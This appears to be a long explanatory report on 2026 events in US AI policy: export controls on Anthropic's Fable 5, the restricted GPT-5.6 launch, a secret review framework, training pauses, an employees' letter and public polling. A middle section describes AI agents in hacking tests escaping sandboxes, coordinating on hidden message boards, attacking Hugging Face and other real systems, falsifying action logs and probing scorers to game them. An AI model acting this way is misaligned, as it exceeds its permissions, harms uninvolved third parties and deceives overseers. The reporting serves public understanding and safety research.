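Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for judging how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, since nobody knows how to prevent all of them. The company has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how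 easy it is to obtain. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would not bind the government, but officials who wanted to recall a model over a low-scoring jailbreak would have to explain why.

Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, assign technical staff to help with government tests, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It offered computing power for government research as well. Anthropic presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work, but it made them on the day the controls ended, so they probably also helped to repair relations.

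### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the model would at first go only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to The Information. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

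OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected such tight limits. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of partners at around 20. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Only the memo describes a government veto over customers, and it is probably the better guide to how the preview worked.

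Officials had not announced a jailbreak or any other specific fault in GPT-5.6. They worried that models able to find software flaws could help foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, according to DW. They also wanted time to build the framework Trump had ordered.

OpenAI's own results gave some support to both caution and release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, did about as well on the ExploitBench hacking test as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. Sol produced only a third as much text in doing so. But it stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

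OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its co-operation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI expected accepting the limits to be the quickest way to a full release.

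The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days.

The government continued to help choose early users after that launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the members of their own security programmes. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can decide who gets a model first without formally approving its release.

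### Whether export controls cover a hosted model

The Commerce Department has not published the order to Anthropic or the legal basis for it. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under this law, the department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern sales to specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national worldwide, which Just Security called unprecedented.

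These letters let the department act quickly. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. The order to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review.

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or transfer the "Mythos or Fable models", but it is questionable whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. A customer in Paris can send requests and receive answers, but never gets the model's weights, and so cannot copy the model or run it without Anthropic.

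The government's best argument is that if export controls covered only the weights, an adversary could get much of the benefit of a controlled model by opening an account. A foreign intelligence service trying to break into a network needs an exploit, and it matters little whether the service runs the model itself or requests the exploit over the internet.

The argument against this reading is that it has no obvious limit. If using a model remotely counts as receiving it, many other online services might need licences for their foreign customers. A narrower reading would treat only dangerous answers, such as working exploits, as exports. That would fit the security concern better, but it would not justify cutting off a foreign student who uses Fable 5 to write essays. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies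 to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality.

A licensing system for AI models could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but calls for any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. That question matters most for developers who publish their weights. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so it would have to base a First Amendment claim on something else, such as its model's answers.

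In an article on the executive order, Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. The export-control law gave the Commerce Department at least an arguable basis, and Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of waiting for a court to decide. Anthropic had good reasons to settle quickly, since its best product was offline and it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 19 days it took to get Fable 5 back. Even a legally doubtful order can therefore be effective, because a company may lose more by fighting it than by obeying.

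### The framework nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace such improvised decisions with a regular process. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

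The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gathers several details of the meeting that came out in the press. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and officials told the companies that they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, which suggests that calling the framework "finished" was an exaggeration.

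Exempting open-weight models leaves a significant gap, because their developers could not recall them the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5. The exemption makes more sense if the best open models are much weaker at hacking, but then it should last only while that remains true.

The White House had good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to fail them to avoid the government's attention, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. These reasons do not explain why the White House also kept the procedure secret. A company could know how long a review may take, who makes the decision and how to challenge it without learning anything about the tests.

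Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask how it assesses models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) raised similar complaints the day after the meeting. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that mainly large companies had read the framework and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A start-up planning a closed model could not prepare for rules its biggest competitors already knew.

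The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to UK AISI because it depends on voluntary access to American models.

On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint public commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. This was self-regulation, and it did not explain when the government would intervene.

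### Safety power, informal licensing or retaliation

Few people in the debate over the events of June oppose giving the government power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supported such a power even in its statement on the day it lost Fable 5, provided that a law sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". ARI, an AI policy group, also wants a defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model that breaks clear standards or seriously endangers the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

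Anthropic's own reports make a strong case for an emergency power. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from that model only in its safeguards. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for models like these. If that happened, officials might have to act within hours. The evidence from June shows why they might need this power, but does not show that the Amazon jailbreak was an emergency.

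Critics object that the government now has this power but no rules for using it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, because it sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic only two weeks before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so it did not agree entirely freely.

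The best evidence for this view is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A procedure is not fully voluntary if an official reminds companies of the penalty for avoiding it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, had suggested in June that the Fable 5 ban might be a preview of how the executive order would work in practice.

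Some members of Congress shared the concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly come as private letters to single companies instead of rules for all companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

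Informal licensing also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but under an unpublished procedure the public might not find out if it did. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the restrictions could also slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Anthropic's tests give this some support, because foreigners who were barred from using Fable 5 under the order could find the same flaws with Kimi K2.7.

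"Licensing" may still be too strong a word, because the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks and the government ultimately let both models go on general sale. In August, OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra. But the informal system is worse for companies than real licensing in one respect, because a licensing system would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal.

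Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that officials were targeting the company. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were in court over this when Lutnick sent the letter. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but the government did not restrict it, which makes the speculation more plausible.

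But GPT-5.5 was a less capable model, so officials may have cared more about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards than about the flaws in Amazon's report. Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. It had worked closely with Anthropic on the approach behind the executive order, and it restored Fable 5 soon after Anthropic had a technical fix. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" at the time.

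The government still treated the two companies very differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order late on a Friday, with a threat of prosecution and no explanation. This could reflect the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration, or the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale. The bad relations more plausibly explain why the order was so harsh than why the government was interested in the model. The Commerce Department could clear up much of the doubt by publicly describing the threat it saw and what a developer must do to remove it.

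## Break-ins by models under test and the calls to slow down

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because of what people might do with them. A few weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a safety test, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had done similar things. Both companies paused part of their training that summer, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down.

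### The Hugging Face break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known software flaw to capture a hidden flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without direct internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

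Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and some were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate. But every sandbox could install software through the same internal service, and agents discovered they could leave messages there. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging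 Face's servers, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They obtained some private data and credentials for several internal systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research network, where they gained full control of a computing cluster. OpenAI found the agents after a security alert on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

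OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using such a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July agents overloaded the installation service, and security staff happened to erase the messages when they rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were, so testing resumed and agents soon set up a new board. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

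### Anthropic's incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had to find a flag on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

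Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, stopping when it concluded that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

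Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 attack from different points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but that decision now looked like luck because the model continued its attack in most reruns.

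The September account is more credible than the July one because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic. The company also admitted that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Other companies had similar problems. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

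### What the agents were trying to do

After six days at OpenAI, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the break-in, it thought they had wanted to steal the test's solutions.

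OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This motive is narrow, and less alarming than a plan to escape human control. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research described the behaviour as score-seeking and found no longer-term scheme. But the agents went to great lengths for a score, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 20% of those METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries METR saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out having missed more skilful falsification.

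Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few refused to take part. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board shortly before and during the attack quickly joined in.

Both companies partly blame reinforcement learning, because a model may discover that cheating earns rewards. OpenAI found that training had rewarded attempts to probe hidden files and test infrastructure, and that these attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 of its own environments known to allow cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems,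 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as badly in those simulations. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't think it was the only cause.

The outside investigation had significant limits. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on often unreliable AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been cut except where noted. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies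 from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-accident investigators have, required by law if companies would not grant it. That would have helped most with the questions METR had to leave out. The published conclusions about motive in Anthropic's incidents are the company's own. In September, METR agreed to investigate those incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

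### Why break-ins caused more alarm than test scores

Reports of high hacking scores usually include a caveat that the results may not carry over to real-world conditions, as UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview did. The July break-in removed some of that doubt. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that abilities seen in UK AISI's tests evidently applied in real-world settings.

The incidents also had victims who had no part in the tests. A bank can prepare for a model's release, but Hugging Face had no warning that another company's experiment might reach its servers. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before its July announcement had not noticed the break-ins.

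Holding back a release would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they happened while the developers were still studying the models. Most safety frameworks concentrate on what a company must do before customers get a model. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions that "no human directed".

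The break-ins are weaker evidence about the products people use. OpenAI built a test after the incident and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic concluded that the misuse filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it announced in July. However, developers have to test a model without such protections to learn its full abilities, so the danger will recur with each new model unless the test environments improve.

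### The pauses in training

OpenAI first stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then resumed it piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the models' behaviour.

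These were partial pauses. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work continued. It was still the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

The new monitoring is a more lasting burden. It adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, which includes reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the system raises its most serious alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

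Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble. On 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. During the pause, Anthropic built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

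Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses "a good first step" but thought companies needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns and stronger preventive controls.

OpenAI's controls failed again within weeks. On 20 September an agent searching for information got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and checked for others by attacking its own system. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took the escape as a sign that the August improvements had been insufficient. By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions that agents had taken before 20 July, some of which affected American and Australian government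 websites.

Asking a chatbot questions is trivial compared with breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI responded just as strongly, evidently because it cared more about the failed barrier than about the small amount of harm. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

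OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The news appeared only around 24 October, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, anyone relying on press reports could have thought that training was still paused.

### The employees' letter

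A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" addressed this problem on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and the number of signers soon reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

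The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN described this as urging the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stayed closer to the text, writing that the signers wanted tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". People who disagree about whether to slow down now could therefore sign the same letter, which probably helps explain why so many senior people signed.

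The tools matter because companies cannot easily check each other. If OpenAI paused a training run, Anthropic would have to take its word for it, and both would have to trust Google and Chinese developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk going first. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work anyway that summer, so short pauses were evidently feasible, though a year-long pause would be much harder.

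### What a limit would measure

By November the discussion had moved on to what companies would limit. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

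Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its perplexity is exp(−average of log p). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on a particular set of exam questions, which models might have seen before.

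Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, because that can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

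The July break-in makes Kaplan's last objection more serious. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes the model's persistence and cheating partly to reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity might have allowed that model, and could have encouraged companies to do more reinforcement learning. A workable agreement would probably need to limit reinforcement learning as well, or test directly for behaviour such as escaping from a sandbox.

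Amodei's essay of 30 November included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in its research. Time is much easier to measure than a model's abilities, but a fixed wait is the same length whether the model turns out to be safe or dangerous. So far the wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it whenever it chooses.

### What governments did

Members of Congress reacted to the break-ins within weeks. An article on Representative Lieu's site says they stepped up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the incidents. President Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

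In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The subpoenas require the companies to hand over evidence or challenge the demand, but not to change how they train or test models. A finding that they had misled consumers could lead to stronger measures.

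California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI's own account may help the state, because the company has acknowledged that staff saw forbidden internet access in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI could answer that the agents combined flaws nobody knew about, and that the people who restarted the tests did not understand what the earlier signs meant. The suit will bind OpenAI only if the state wins an order or the two sides settle.

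International responses were broader but weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, the promise most relevant to the summer's break-ins. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

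Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His call covered AI risks in general and does not bind any government or company.

### Whether the incidents caused the slowdown

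Besides the break-ins, OpenAI had another reason to slow down that summer, because it was worried about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow work on that model. Later that month, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The break-in still seems the more likely cause of the first pause, because OpenAI began pausing training in late July and decided only on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Astra better explains why the restrictions lasted and became stricter, and OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra when it announced that its largest run was on hold. Its remark to reporters was about the safeguards, not what had started the pause. Anthropic had no comparable finding about a new model that summer and presented its own pauses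 as a response to the incidents.

Political pressure explains the pauses less well. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests five days before the publication of the employees' letter, which some people in the industry credited with the pauses. The FTC confirmed its subpoenas and California sued after training had resumed. OpenAI's second pause seems to have begun before the company disclosed in September that agents had misbehaved on federal websites, although it looked like damage control because OpenAI announced it within hours of the disclosure. If training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, it had stopped around 20 September, the day of the new escape and several days before the disclosure. An OpenAI employee's announcement that work with the most capable models "remains stopped" also suggests that the pause had already begun.

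Both companies were reportedly preparing share offerings, as Nolan noted, but the offerings are a poor explanation for why the pauses began. Investors might want to see that the companies could control their models, but they also want new products, which gave the companies a reason to hurry. If the pauses had mainly been a display for investors, the companies would probably have announced them promptly. OpenAI revealed its first pause only after the two weeks were over, and Anthropic waited until most of its training had restarted. The offerings may still have influenced how the companies described the pauses.

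Anthropic had also slowed some work before anyone knew of the break-ins. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments. The same month it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

The incidents are therefore the best explanation for the pauses of July, August and September, but not for every delay that year. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next models. The earlier pauses may have made that decision easier to defend to staff and investors, since both companies had paused training and neither had clearly fallen behind its competitors.

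## Public trust and demand for regulation

Most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI before the events of 2026. In a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that ended on 5 October 2025, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but a Fox News poll of registered voters that December had a similar result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

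High support for regulation in late 2026 is not evidence that test results caused it. A change in opinion after a test result is published would be better evidence, but only if nothing else in the same months explains the change.

### Support, worry and trust

Support for AI regulation depends heavily on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an early October survey by the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24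 to 27 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Support for a pause varies even more between polls. Common Dreams reported in September that more than two-thirds of voters in a Data for Progress poll backed a proposed bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. Many people who support a pause when it is the only proposal apparently prefer a milder option when one is available.

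Support for safety also doesn't show what people would give up for it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety.

Worry was widespread too. In the week before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In September, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting by themselves.

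In the same Quinnipiac poll, most people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies: 45% had none at all, 29% had "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% picked a new federal agency, and 21% picked AI companies.

This is encouraging for third-party evaluators such as METR, but the question was about regulating AI rather than testing it, and few respondents have probably heard of METR. The description also excludes government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI. Respondents might trust an evaluator less if they learned that the developer decides what the evaluator can see.

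### Before and after the main findings

Only a few pollsters asked the same question before and after the main events of 2026. The table uses their figures, including earlier results from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

| Question | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | The blackmail experiment; growing fear of job losses |
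| Same question (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Mythos Preview, the Fable 5 order, the break-ins, the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | Mythos Preview; restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | All the main findings of 2026; most of the election campaign |
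| AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 | Release of Astra, OpenAI's second pause, the end of GPT-6.1; the last months of the campaign |

Annenberg's survey is the best test of the findings of spring 2026, because 1,241 people answered both rounds. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-ins can have had little effect on the answers. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2), and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Given the margins of error, a moderate shift in opinion after Mythos is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

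The same survey was able to detect a large shift in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61%. Data centres are visible and many people blame them for higher electricity bills, whereas most people could not use Mythos. People also did not report hearing more about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second, so the warnings that alarmed bank regulators may not have reached most people.

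No repeated poll question isolates the effect of the July break-ins. Quinnipiac's figures cover everything that happened from April to late September, including the break-ins, and show almost no change in how many people expected AI to do them more harm than good. However, that question is about daily life, so it could miss a rise in fear of a future catastrophe, the effect that matters most here. Someone who read about the Hugging Face attack might become more afraid of such a catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful at work.

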